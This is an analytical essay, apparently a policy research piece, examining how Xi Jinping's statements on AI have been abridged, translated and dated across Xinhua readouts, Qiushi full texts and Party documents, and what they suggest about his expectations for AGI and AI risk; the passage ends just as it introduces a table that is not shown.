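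Arcesati was right, because a fuller text exists. *Qiushi* published it on 1 June 2026, four months after the session, and its editors (2026) identify it as the speech of 30 January. The newsletter Sinocism has an English version, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). Xi discusses risk in the last of his five numbered points. In the Chinese text he asks for monitoring, warning and response systems, and for officials to act in advance against new types of risk, such as technology escaping control, breakdowns of ethical norms and the misuse of data (前瞻应对技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用等新型风险).

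Between January and June, state media published at least six versions of the speech. Three were in English: Xinhua's report *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026); a two-sentence item with the same title from CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel; and Xinhua's *Xi's article on developing future industries to be published* (2026), which announced the *Qiushi* text.

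| Version | Date (2026) | What it contains about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua readout, Chinese | 31 January | "Related risks" |
| Xinhua report, English | 31 January | "Related risks" |
| CGTN item, English | 31 January | Nothing |
| Xinhua summary of the article, Chinese | 31 May | The monitoring, warning and response systems, but none of the three named risks |
| Xinhua summary of the article, English | 31 May | Only a general call for both development and security |
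| Full text in *Qiushi*, Chinese | 1 June | The systems and the three named risks, including technology escaping control |

Xinhua seems to have cut Xi's warning as part of ordinary shortening rather than to hide his fears. The full speech is roughly twice as long as the Chinese readout, which also omits his complaint about local governments that follow fashions and burn money, his demand for "extraordinary measures" against foreign chokepoints, his list of six priority technologies and the line about the elephant. Some of these passages are as awkward as the warning, while others are merely detailed.

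The state also let Chinese readers see the full text, which appeared in the Party's leading journal and on the website of Shanghai University of Electric Power. But some officials may never have seen the warning. When the Party committee of Jishou University studied the article on 12 June, its materials contained Xinhua's summary, which left out the three risks.

Xinhua's news report on the Shanghai speech, as the *People's Daily* carried it, similarly omits the sentence about preventing loss of control. It goes straight from Xi's offer of weather-warning systems to 30 countries to his closing good wishes. But the report keeps the demand for permanent human control, which is hardly more reassuring, so Xinhua's editors were evidently not avoiding the subject.

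The January warning about "technology escaping control" (技术失控) is four characters in a speech of about 2,000, and Xi gives it as one of three examples. He was talking about six industries, including embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and biomanufacturing, where something might escape control in a quite different way. "Sounded the alarm" is therefore a strong description. There is also a small chance that Xi did not say the words in January and that editors added them in the spring. The safest claim is that Xi had put his name to a warning about technology escaping control by 1 June 2026, and probably by 30 January.

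The gap matters more for what it implies about other readouts, such as the one from April 2025 in which Helen Toner found no mention of AGI. No full text of that speech seems to be public, and if Xinhua shortened it as much as the January one, about half of what Xi said is missing. He may have discussed AGI at length there, or not at all. Toner's observation is correct, but it shows what Xinhua chose to publish and is only weak evidence of what Xi said.

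The January text is a slightly better test because we have all of it. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence either. This favours the industrial reading only slightly, because AI was not the session's subject.

### Which texts can show most

We should give a sentence about AI's dangers more weight if it comes from a text that is closer to Xi's full words, or from one he addressed to people who have to act on it. On those two grounds, the kinds of text rank roughly as follows.

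| Rank | Kind of text | Why it is useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full text of a speech to the Party or to Chinese scientists | Contains the detail, and the listeners have to carry it out | May come out months later, after editing |
| 2 | Full text of a speech to foreigners | Exact words on a known date | Xi wants to win over the audience |
| 3 | Passages in edited collections | May include internal remarks | Editors choose them and remove the context |
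| 4 | Chinese readout of a study session | Quick, and officials treat it as guidance | Leaves out perhaps half of the speech |
| 5 | Readouts of meetings with foreign leaders, and letters | Show what Xi wants a particular person to hear | Short, polite and selective |
| 6 | Official English summaries | Show what Beijing wants foreigners to notice | Often shorter still |
| 7 | Plans and other collective documents | Show what the whole leadership can agree on | Not in Xi's voice |
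| 8 | Commentaries by journals, ministries and officials | Show which ideas are acceptable | Somebody else's opinion |

This ranking is not strict. A long readout on AI may be more informative than a full speech that mentions AI once, and ranks 1 and 2 are hard to choose between when the foreign speech is entirely about AI, as the Shanghai one was. Arcesati considers that speech among Xi's most significant public statements on AI, partly because outsiders had previously seen only summaries of his most substantive ones.

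The lowest rank causes more trouble than expected because *Qiushi* prints Xi's speeches alongside other people's articles. Its editorial board wrote *How Future Industries Will Shape the Future of Industrial Development* (2026) to accompany the January speech. The article opens with mechanical arms controlled by thought, humanoid robots running marathons and science fiction coming true, while Xi's text contains nothing so excited. Xi also did not sign the warning about AI and human survival that the journal published in November 2026, so it needs the same care.

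### Translating 安全: safe or secure

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translator has to choose. In English, "safety" suggests protection from accidents and from machines that misbehave, while "security" suggests protection from spies, criminals and hostile states. The choice can push an English reader toward the frontier reading or away from it.

Xi's slogan for AI has been the same in Chinese since 2018: 安全、可靠、可控, literally "safe/secure, reliable, controllable". Its English has changed twice.

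| Speech | Chinese | English version |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 安全、可靠、可控 | "secure, reliable, and controllable" (DigiChina) |
| April 2025 | 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, reliable and controllable" (Xinhua) |
| July 2026 | 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" (official English text) |

The English translations alone could wrongly suggest that Xi began with national security, turned to AI safety in 2025 and then decided that he wanted both. In the last version, the official translators used two English words for 安全 and dropped "reliable". The omission is unfortunate because reliability is the part of the slogan that comes closest to addressing whether a system does what its makers intended.

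The official English translation of the Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), departs further from the Chinese just before the slogan. In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese, Xi says that China gives equal weight to development and 安全 (坚持发展和安全并重). English readers could take the sentence as a sign of growing worry about danger, but that emphasis comes from the translation. The Chinese wording repeats the usual instruction to officials to balance the two goals.

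The translators also chose "security" for one of the speech's four big questions, about algorithms that take part in decisions. In *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), a more literal version that the AI model Claude translated and Sinocism edited and published, the question is how to guarantee "safety". "Safety" seems the better choice here because the worry is about the algorithm's part in the decision and doesn't involve an attacker, but the Chinese allows either word.

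### Translating 可控 and 自主可控

The April 2025 readout contains the word 可控 (controllable) twice, in quite different senses. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* prints the Chinese beside the English, which makes the difference easy to see.

Near the end, Xi wants AI itself to be 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable). Earlier, just after discussing advanced chips, he wants China to build a 自主可控 (autonomously controllable) system of basic hardware and software for AI. 自主可控 is about supply chains. A chip is 自主可控 if China can keep making it when foreign suppliers refuse to help, even if the chip runs an AI that nobody can control.

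CSIS translates the phrase as an "autonomous, controllable, and coordinated" system. Each word is accurate, but in English an "autonomous" AI system is one that acts without a person directing it, so readers could think the sentence is about AI agents that act on their own but stay under human control. State media have used both "independent" and "autonomous". Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), dated 27 April, has "independent, controllable", which is much clearer. Two days later, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) had "autonomous, controllable".

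Searching for the Chinese characters doesn't remove the problem. In the 2018 speech, the 自主 in "autonomous operation" describes machines acting by themselves, but in 自主可控 it describes a country acting by itself. An analyst who counted every 自主 or 可控 as evidence of concern about AI's behaviour would wrongly include many remarks about semiconductors.

The two Xinhua versions of April 2025 also differ on a word that has mattered in the debate. The 27 April version refers to "unprecedented" risks, a phrase Scott Singer drew attention to, while the 29 April version refers to risks "not seen before". Xi's phrase for the risks is 前所未遇, "never encountered before". For the opportunities he uses 前所未有, the ordinary Chinese for "unprecedented". In English, "unprecedented" often implies enormous, whereas 前所未遇 means that the risks are new, without implying anything about their size.

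### Translating "when machines begin to think"

The first of Xi's four questions in Shanghai was 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处? The official English translation is "How to get along with thinking machines?" Sinocism translates it as "when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?"

In the official translation, thinking machines already exist and need managing. The literal translation refers to the moment when machines start to think, and a reader who believes that Xi takes AGI seriously might think he is looking ahead to it.

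The Chinese supports neither inference very well. Chinese verbs have no tense, so 当 ("when") could introduce something in the future or something already happening. The other three questions have the same form. They ask what to do when algorithms take part in decisions, when technology challenges ethics and when the AI gap between rich and poor countries keeps widening, all of which were happening in 2026. Xi's drafters probably thought that what the first question describes was happening too, in the loose sense that people say a chatbot thinks. So the literal translation is better, but it is not a forecast of AGI.

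The official English is weaker than the Chinese in the sentence about loss of control. Xi uses the construction 越……越 ("the more ... the more") to say that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). The English version begins "With AI advancing at a staggering speed" and then lists things that "we must" do, including to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". It mentions the speed only as background and loses the idea that the need for safeguards grows as AI advances faster.

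Xi connects progress in AI with a growing need to keep it under control, a connection English readers have mostly missed. This is some evidence for the frontier reading, but faster progress would also call for better safeguards if the danger were fraud, hacking or chatbots that criticise the Party.

### When the English is shorter

Official English versions are often shorter than the Chinese. In 2018, DigiChina's editors noted that state media had released much less in English about the first AI session, so they translated the Chinese report. Xinhua's English report in January 2026 omitted, among other things, Xi's order that officials study frontier science. But both English versions of the April 2025 readout are nearly as full as the Chinese, and the Shanghai speech is complete in both languages. Readers can't tell from an English version alone whether it has been shortened.

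### Rules for quoting Xi on AI

- Print the Chinese beside any word that the argument depends on, above all 安全, 可控 and 失控.
- Write "Xi said" for a full text, and "according to Xinhua's summary, Xi said" for a readout.
- Give the date of the speech as well as the date of publication. For the January 2026 warning, these are 30 January and 1 June.
- Before calling a phrase new, search for it in earlier speeches and in government plans.
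- Count a sentence once, however many speeches, statements and translations repeat it.
- Do not write that Xi "did not mention" something if only a readout is available. Write that Xinhua did not report it, and check *Qiushi* again a year later.

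## Xi's language before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Xi spoke at one Politburo session on AI before that date, on 31 October 2018, and one after it, on 25 April 2025. If the rapid progress of language models changed what he expects of AI, these speeches ought to show it. Both followed an expert's lecture, and Xinhua published a summary of each. A difference in wording between them is therefore better evidence of such a change than a difference between, say, a letter to a conference and a summit speech.

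In 2018 Xi said a good deal about risk that Xinhua did not report at the time, including a remark about powerful AI that is more alarming than anything in the 2025 readout. Analysts who compared the two summaries in 2025 thought Xi sounded more concerned about risk than before, and in the summaries he did.

### The two readouts side by side

The table compares the Chinese readouts from 2018 and 2025. DigiChina translated the 2018 readout. Many official websites carry the 2025 readout in full, including the website of Zhejiang province's transport department.

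| | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the session | The state of AI development and its trends (发展现状和趋势) | Strengthening the development and regulation of AI (发展和监管) |
| What Xi calls AI | A "strategic technology" (战略性技术) leading this round of scientific and industrial change | The same, except that "this round" is now "a new round" |
| What AI should do | Bring new growth to every industry, improve public services, help to govern society (社会治理) | Upgrade old industries, open up new ones, change how scientists do research (科研范式变革) |
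| What China must master | Key core technologies (关键核心技术) | Core technologies such as advanced chips and basic software (高端芯片、基础软件) |
| The risk sentence | Study and prevent "potential risks" (潜在风险) | Opportunities never had before (前所未有) and risks never encountered before (前所未遇) |
| Remedies | Research on legal, ethical and social issues; laws, institutions and ethical rules | Laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical norms; technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) |
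| The final demand | Safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控) | The same |

In DigiChina's 2025 forum, Helen Toner found the later readout most notable for its consistency, given how much the technology had changed. Xi still called AI a strategic technology, wanted China to master the core technologies and used the same three adjectives. ChinaTalk's contributor points out that in both years he thought China was weak in basic research and strong in data and market size. But drafters repeat such wording by habit, so we can't tell from it whether ChatGPT changed his mind.

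Some of Xi's more ambitious language from 2018 is missing from his reported remarks in 2025. In 2018 he urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" of AI and make "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs" in theories, methods, tools and systems. In 2025 he asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, but Xinhua's report did not include the words "transformative" or "disruptive". The Jamestown Foundation, which sees Beijing moving steadily toward AGI, thought the 2018 call for disruptive breakthroughs presupposed AGI. By that reasoning, Xi should have been more emphatic in 2025, when AGI looked much closer, but he was less so. Xinhua may have cut the adjectives for length, but the change doesn't support the idea that Beijing's commitment to AGI is growing.

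The language that replaced them is more practical, which favours the industrial reading. "Application-oriented" (应用导向) is now in the headline and the opening paragraph, whereas in 2018 Xi's similar remark about letting demand guide research came well down the text. Xi also now wants companies to lead the innovation system. According to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, this was the first time the top leadership had explicitly endorsed that direction, after years of relying on universities and state institutes.

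The order to use AI to change scientific research is weak evidence the other way. In 2018 Xi wanted AI to raise productivity and improve services such as schools, hospitals and care for the elderly. By 2025 he also wanted it to speed up discovery "in every field", in CSET's translation, which is a larger role. Johanna Costigan noticed that "paradigm shift", the phrase Xi used, was spreading in Party writing that spring. A *People's Daily* article in March had used it for AI that redefines the limits of human wisdom, but also for the upgrading of traditional industries. AI could change research in the way Xi described without being AGI. AlphaFold, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, had already changed how biologists work and had won its makers a Nobel Prize in 2024.

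Xi also ended his remarks at the 2025 session by discussing help for poorer countries in the Global South, a subject that is not in the 2018 readout.

Xi's warning about AI's risks took up about as much room in the 2025 readout as in the 2018 one, with two sentences in each. In 2018, Xinhua put them near the end of a paragraph about housing, transport, smart cities and policing. In 2025, they formed their own paragraph. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou were struck that safety had an entire paragraph, because such documents usually have only a sentence or two on it, but this paragraph was no longer than that. Regulation had also become part of the session's official subject, and "potential" risks had become risks never encountered before. Wagner and Zhou believed this was the first time the leadership had described AI's risks in such terms.

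### What Xinhua left out in 2018

A fuller version of Xi's speech of 31 October 2018 has been public since at least April 2023. It is in *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a collection of his remarks on science and technology that a municipal office compiled for a Party study campaign. Seven of its passages come from the speech. Five match Xinhua's readout closely, and the other two are mostly about risk.

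In one of these, Xi says that AI, like other technical advances, is a "double-edged sword" (双刃剑). He warns that it may change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge international norms. He then tells the Politburo that the British physicist Stephen Hawking once said the rise of powerful AI might be the best thing for humanity or the worst (可能是最好的事情，也可能是最糟糕的事情). Xi concludes that officials must prepare early and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

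In the other passage Xi complains that China's research on AI safety is relatively weak and that its policies and laws lag behind. He asks for a system to supervise and assess AI safety, research on what AI means for national security and state secrets, and a safety monitoring and early warning mechanism (安全监测预警机制).

This is a local compilation, so it carries less authority than a volume from the Party's history and literature institute. But both passages end with wording that Xinhua published. The passage that mentions Hawking ends with the three familiar adjectives, and the one about weak research ends with the readout's sentence on law and ethics. Xinhua probably shortened Xi's remarks and kept the ends. Neither passage contains the phrase "potential risks", so it may be Xinhua's summary of a much longer and grimmer discussion.

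Several judgements about Xi's 2025 remarks rest on the shorter readouts and need correcting. Scott Singer called "unprecedented risks and challenges" Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns up to then, and ChinaTalk's contributor thought the discussion of safety was more forward-leaning than in 2018. Both judgements hold for the readouts but are at least doubtful for the speeches themselves, because the earlier statement that powerful AI may be the worst thing for humanity is more direct than the 2025 statement that AI brings new kinds of risk.

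Xi had already asked for monitoring and early warning in 2018. In January 2019 he told provincial and ministerial leaders to speed up work on a monitoring and early-warning system for the security of science and technology, and on laws covering AI, gene editing, self-driving cars and drones. In 2025 he added emergency response. Wagner and Zhou were right that the three-part phrase had not appeared before, and they noted that national ethics guidelines from 2021 and a revised emergency plan from February 2025 contained similar mechanisms. Xi's staff could have borrowed from the February plan.

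Much of the 2018 warning was borrowed too, from the State Council's 2017 AI plan. The plan lists the same four harms in almost the same words, and includes the same system of supervision and assessment, concern for state secrets, and mechanism for monitoring and early warning. It also contains the slogan's three adjectives, so the slogan is at least a year older than Xi's first Politburo speech on AI. The plan doesn't mention Hawking, so somebody chose him for this speech, and Xi was willing to cite him to the Politburo.

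Xi's quotation of Hawking is modest evidence for the frontier reading, and probably the best there is from before 2026. It shows that Xi had come across the idea that very powerful AI could be a catastrophe, and thought it respectable enough to repeat. He could have called for precautions by citing only jobs and privacy, but he (or his drafters) also raised the fate of humanity. A leader who thought of AI purely as factory equipment would have been less likely to do that. Still, Xi reported Hawking's opinion without saying that he shared it, and the dangers he listed on his own account are ones that quite ordinary software can cause. Speechwriters also like famous names, and this quotation was easy to find in Chinese, since Hawking had said the same thing by video to a technology conference in Beijing in April 2017. The quotation doesn't show whether Xi thought such powerful systems were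 likely, or how soon.

Xi cited Hawking four years before ChatGPT came out, which also weakens the case that ChatGPT changed his mind. If he already thought the danger worth raising then, a warning in 2025 could be the same opinion in different words.

We can make one comparison using Xi's fuller words from both before and after ChatGPT. In 2018 he listed the dangers as jobs, law and ethics, privacy, and international norms. In his January 2026 speech on future industries, he listed technology escaping control, breakdowns of ethical norms and the misuse of data. The later list omits jobs and adds loss of control. The 2026 speech covered several technologies besides AI, and what Xi means by loss of control is a separate question. Still, the change is in his own published wording, so Xinhua's editing can't explain it.

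In 2018 Xi described AI as a double-edged sword that "may" bring problems. In July 2026 he said the double-edged effect was more apparent, which supports Trivium China's view that his tone had darkened.

### The Party texts between the sessions

Between the two sessions the leadership produced several texts on AI that people often quote as Xi's. Hardly any of the wording is his.

| Date | Text | What it contains on AI | Whose words |
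|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2023 | Readout of a Politburo meeting on the economy | Attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 and to preventing risks | Collective, with Xi in the chair |
| 30 May 2023 | Report of a National Security Commission meeting | Raise the level of security governance for network data and AI | Collective, with Xi in the chair |
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI brings risks that are "hard to foresee" (难以预知) | Government document that Xi announced |
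| 18 July 2024 | Decision of the Third Plenum | Set up a system to oversee AI safety | Central Committee; Xi led the drafting |

The Politburo's line of April 2023 is the most important, because it contains 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The full line, given by Fynn Heide in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, says that the leaders want officials to attach importance to developing AGI, create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. Heide considers this the first time a Politburo readout promoted the technology. The sentence begins with "the meeting pointed out" (会议指出), the standard formula for what the members have agreed. Xi presided and must have approved it, but it isn't a quotation from him.

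Foreign readers took the sentence as a response to ChatGPT, which was five months old. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported that China's leaders had gone public with their concerns about the potential risks of AGI. That makes the sentence sound more alarming than it is. The leaders asked first for development, then for innovation, and then mentioned risks without specifying them. Since this was an economic meeting, they could have meant fraud, wasted investment or chatbots giving politically unacceptable answers about the Party.

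Heide leaves open whether the Politburo meant AGI or general-purpose AI. He cites *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policy. When it quoted the Politburo's sentence, it defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Much of this would fit an enthusiastic description of ChatGPT. The definition doesn't require a machine to match people at most intellectual work, though a system that fully had all four qualities would come close.

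Beijing's city government responded within weeks with plans to pool computing power for companies that train large models. In one document, it called the need for computing power "urgent". The city also wanted research on getting models to follow human intentions, which Heide counts as the kind of safety research that leading Western laboratories do. These plans show that officials took the Politburo's line as support for large models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence of whether Xi was thinking of anything beyond it.

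A month later, the National Security Commission met and called for a higher level of AI safety governance. Heide attributes this call to Xi, an easy mistake because he heads the commission and the English headline of Xinhua's report, *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), names him. In Xinhua's Chinese report, Xi's own remarks are about the complicated security situation and the need to modernise the security system, and don't mention AI. The AI phrase comes later, after "the meeting stressed" (会议强调), in a list that starts with political security. The commission also approved a document on a national system for monitoring risks and giving early warning. The document covers national security in general, so the April 2025 call for such a system in AI partly extended an existing programme to one more field.

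The *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 describes AI's risks as "hard to foresee", which seems to fall between "potential" in 2018 and "never encountered before" in 2025. The sequence is weak evidence that Xi grew steadily more worried as AI improved, because the phrases come from a readout, a diplomatic document and another readout, and the order breaks down once we put Hawking at the beginning. The initiative's wording on governance connects it more clearly with 2025. It calls for an AI governance framework and standards "with broad consensus" (具有广泛共识), and the 2025 readout closes with almost the same words, so part of what was new to the Politburo session had been standard diplomatic language for eighteen months.

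The Third Plenum of July 2024 adopted a decision with more than 300 reforms, including the system for overseeing AI safety that *The Economist* noticed. The State Council had planned such a system in 2017 and Xi had asked for one in 2018, so officials should already have been building it for years. The plenum may have repeated the instruction because leaders were more worried, or only because nobody had carried it out. ChinaTalk's contributor thought that the order had produced little of substance by the spring of 2025.

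Xi had a larger part in the decision than in the other collective texts. He led the group that drafted it and presented it to the Central Committee in an explanation (说明) under his own name. He is therefore responsible for its line on AI, but the explanation doesn't show that he took a special interest in that line, because in it he argued for the reforms as a whole. The decision also called for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI, in a part about the internet and public opinion. The leadership was therefore willing to name generative AI in 2024, so its absence from the 2025 readout can't mean that the subject was too new or too sensitive.

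### Whether Xi has used the words himself

No text published in Xi's own name appears to use the terms AGI (通用人工智能) or superintelligence (超级智能). Neither is in the passages we have from 2018, the readout of April 2025 or the full speech of January 2026. An American claim that he accepted the name "super intelligence" in September 2026 is disputed, and it isn't a text in his name.

The closest Xi has come to using the term AGI is "powerful AI" (强大人工智能), in the quotation from Hawking. Someone searching carelessly could mistake this for 强人工智能 ("strong AI"), the other Chinese name for AGI, which differs by one character. Xi's phrase uses the ordinary adjective for "powerful", the word in Hawking's English.

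His staff certainly knew the term for AGI. It was in the 2017 plan from which they took much of the 2018 speech, and Xi presided over the Politburo when it used the term in 2023. In April 2025 he gave a speech entirely about AI, and Xinhua's report of it did not mention AGI. If he had wanted officials to treat AGI as a national goal, he would probably have said so in that speech, and Xinhua would probably have reported it. He therefore probably did not set AGI as an explicit goal then. The omission is much weaker evidence about what he expects, since he might think AGI is probable and still tell officials to work on chips and factories.

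Chinese scholars who write about Xi's thinking on AI pay little attention to AGI either. In *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略* (2024), Yang Xiujun, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, sorts his statements into four themes: strategic opportunity, technology's power to improve other work, ethical norms and people's livelihood. Her abstract credits Xi with a deep sense of impending danger but doesn't use the term AGI. Scholars in her position are supposed to explain what the leader has said, so they would probably have given AGI its own theme if it had been a theme in the texts available to them.

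After the 2025 session, commentators had to work out what the risks "never encountered before" were. Zhang Xin's article *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, in the Chinese edition of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, listed biased algorithms, misuse of data, leaks of private information, deepfakes, lost jobs, ethical failures and, last, "even" technology escaping control. This list is Zhang's interpretation, and Xi's own lists from 2018 and 2026 are better guides to what he meant.

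### What could explain the changes

ChatGPT is a good explanation for the Politburo's sentence of April 2023. The timing fits, the term 通用人工智能 was new to a Politburo readout, and the city plans that followed were about large models. It explains the speech of April 2025 less well, because that came almost two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. ChinaTalk's contributor suggests that the delay may reflect how long the Party takes to digest such events. The first study session on AI came a similar time after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The contributor dates the match to November 2016, but it took place in March of that year, 31 months before the first session. The gap between ChatGPT and the second session was 29 months. Two cases are too few to establish a regular interval, but they suggest that both sessions followed a surprise from abroad.

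DeepSeek explains the date better, because the company released its most impressive models in December 2024 and January 2025, and a lecture to the Politburo takes about three months to prepare. Its success also fits the confident passages in the readout, such as Xi's praise for a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in China's AI strength and his wish for companies to lead. Kristy Loke, however, thought that DeepSeek had not changed the strategy, since Xi confirmed the existing balance between state support and the market. She is probably right, but DeepSeek could still be the reason the Politburo scheduled a lecture on AI.

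American export controls explain Xi's emphasis on chips. Washington had restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China since October 2022, and in April 2025 further rules, the AI Diffusion Framework, were about to take effect. Paul Triolo read Xi's call for home-grown chips and software as a direct response to what the leadership probably saw as an "existential threat" from falling behind. But Xi had wanted this independence long before the controls. On 22 October 2018, nine days before the first session on AI, he told the appliance maker Gree that China should make its core technologies autonomously controllable (自主可控). The controls made this general demand more specific. A leader who needed chips only for better phones and cars would also resent losing them, and the controls have no obvious connection with Xi's warning about risk.

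Some of the change may simply reflect the passage of time. Any government's vocabulary changes in six and a half years, and the Party had adopted many phrases for reasons unrelated to AI. "Global South", for example, became common in Chinese diplomacy in those years. Kevin Neville, a researcher who contributed to DigiChina's forum, warned against treating the session as peculiar to AI or to China. He said governments everywhere were responding to economic volatility, geopolitical rivalry and environmental stress.

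Toner's inference from the choice of Zheng Nanning, a computer-vision specialist, deserves the same caution. China's legislature also chose a professor of computer vision, Tan Tieniu, to lecture its standing committee on AI in 2018; the text is in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Zheng had also helped to found China's first AI institute in 1986, according to Geopolitechs. The organisers may have chosen him for his seniority, and many senior figures in Chinese AI come from computer vision.

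Chips, diplomacy and older plans don't explain three of the changes. Regulation became part of the session's subject, the warning got a paragraph to itself, and Xi described the risks as new. The most natural cause of all three is real progress in AI, whether he had ChatGPT or DeepSeek in mind. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using systems that could write, program and imitate a human voice, and China had already begun to regulate them. Any leader would have needed to say more about risk than in 2018. A leader who expected superhuman machines would have had an additional reason, but we would see roughly the same three changes from one who didn't.

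## How large a change Xi describes

Apart from AI's risks, Xi mostly discusses what it will do for the economy, science and China's standing. If he expects machines to surpass people, some of these remarks should describe a larger change than a technology on the scale of electricity could bring.

### Steam, electricity and the internet

Xi began his July 2026 speech in Shanghai with past technologies. In the official English text, the steam engine "heralded the industrial civilization", electricity brightened up modern society, and the internet brought the world together. He said each reshaped work and life and made a "giant leap" in development possible. He then described the present as a new round of technological revolution and an unprecedented period of innovation in AI.

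Comparing AI to these technologies implies that it will change almost every industry, probably over decades. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1920. Factory owners had been using one large steam engine to drive all their machines through belts and shafts. To get the full benefit of electricity, they had to give each machine its own motor and then rearrange the building. Xi cares a great deal about how fast factories, hospitals and schools adopt AI, as a leader who expects it to spread in this way would.

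The comparison leaves open whether AI will act or do research on its own. A steam engine could do the work of many horses, but it could not design a better engine. Xi compares these technologies by their effects on the economy and society, so he could include AI whether he thinks of it as a machine that people operate or one that will eventually operate without them.

People who expect much more from AI compare it with the same earlier inventions but say it will surpass them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. In Shanghai, Xi didn't claim that AI would surpass the earlier inventions. He did say that the present revolution is advancing "at a faster pace", but this resembles a stock Chinese phrase, 加速演进, which means that the revolution is moving faster than it recently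 was, not faster than steam spread.

Xi's comparison of AI to electricity slightly favours the industrial reading, because a leader who expected superintelligence might find the comparison too modest. It would be stronger evidence if he had been speaking to Party officials, because a president opening an international conference has good reason to choose an uncontroversial and unthreatening comparison.

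### Did Xi call AI "epoch-making"?

Xi had reportedly already made such comparisons to Chinese officials in January 2026, in stronger language. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" on 20 January. He was speaking to the heads of ministries and provinces at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article that cites state media, gives the phrase as "epoch-making major technological revolution" and adds that Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

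The phrase is missing from the official versions of his speech. Xinhua's English readout, *Xi stresses securing good start for new five-year plan* (2026), does not mention AI. *Xi Addresses Key Provincial & Ministerial Officials on 15th FYP* (2026), from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, prints the Chinese readout with a translation. In it, Xi tells officials to watch the new technological revolution and wants industry to move toward intelligentization (智能化), which means building AI into equipment and production, but he doesn't name AI.

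*Qiushi* published the full text on 30 April. Xi names AI once in this version, saying that the technological revolution "represented by" AI (以人工智能为代表) is making accelerating breakthroughs and giving rise to new ways of producing, living, learning and working. The text does not contain 划时代, the usual Chinese for "epoch-making", or any of the three historical comparisons. It also lacks the warning in *The Star*'s report that AI must not "spiral out of control", and mentions only "some latent hazards" (一些潜在隐患).

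Xi may still have used the phrase. Tom's Hardware also quotes him warning officials in the speech not to rush blindly into new industries or "abandon the old in favor of the new". The warning is in neither readout but appears in the *Qiushi* text (不能一哄而上、跟风冒进，更不能喜新厌旧). So someone who wrote about the speech early in the year had seen more of it than the readouts contain.

The newspapers probably got the phrase from Xinhua. According to Trivium China, Xinhua reported on 24 January that the balance between developing AI and managing its security risks had featured prominently at the session. If that report was their source, *Qiushi*'s editors may have cut the phrase from the speech, or Xinhua's reporter may have been paraphrasing. Xi probably said something similar, but the phrase is not in any text published under his name, so it is safest to attribute it to newspapers citing state media.

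It is also unclear whether Xi meant AI alone. Tom's Hardware applied "epoch-making" to AI, but also reported that Xi grouped AI with quantum computing and biotechnology as frontier technologies. The Star applied the phrase to a revolution that China was about to enter. In the full text, Xi also discusses the wider revolution, with AI as its representative. If he did say "epoch-making", he more likely meant the revolution as a whole. Similarly, Tom's Hardware presented his warning against rushing in as advice about spending on AI, but in the *Qiushi* text Xi is talking about "new quality productive forces", his term for growth based on advanced technology of any kind.

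The word "epoch-making" is weaker evidence of what Xi expects than the headlines suggested. The steam engine was epoch-making too, so a speaker could use the word while expecting only step 1 of the scale. If the reports are accurate, the historical comparisons are more useful evidence, because Xi used them with his own officials six months before he used them with foreigners.

### Planning for 2026 to 2030

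The rest of the January speech is better evidence than the disputed phrase, because Xi was telling the people who run China what to expect during the next five-year plan. He gave two examples of important changes they needed to understand: the revolution represented by AI, and China's move from a growing population to a shrinking one, with fewer children and more old people. He evidently counts AI among the largest forces acting on the country.

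He then set ordinary tasks. He wanted officials to keep manufacturing at a reasonable share of the economy, encourage consumption, and avoid building infrastructure too far ahead of demand. He also praised carrying out a plan once it is settled and not changing it at will (定了就抓落实，不随意更改).

The speech is fairly good evidence that Xi was not planning on AGI within five years, but almost no evidence about what he expects by 2040. If he had expected AGI before 2030, he would have had good reason to warn these officials that much of the plan might soon be out of date. He might have shared that expectation only with a smaller circle, but he would still have wanted his ministries to allow for it in their planning.

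### The lowest step that fits

The table lists several other claims Xi has made about what AI does or will do. It shows the lowest step of the scale at which each claim could be true, and what he would have to mean for the claim to require a higher step.

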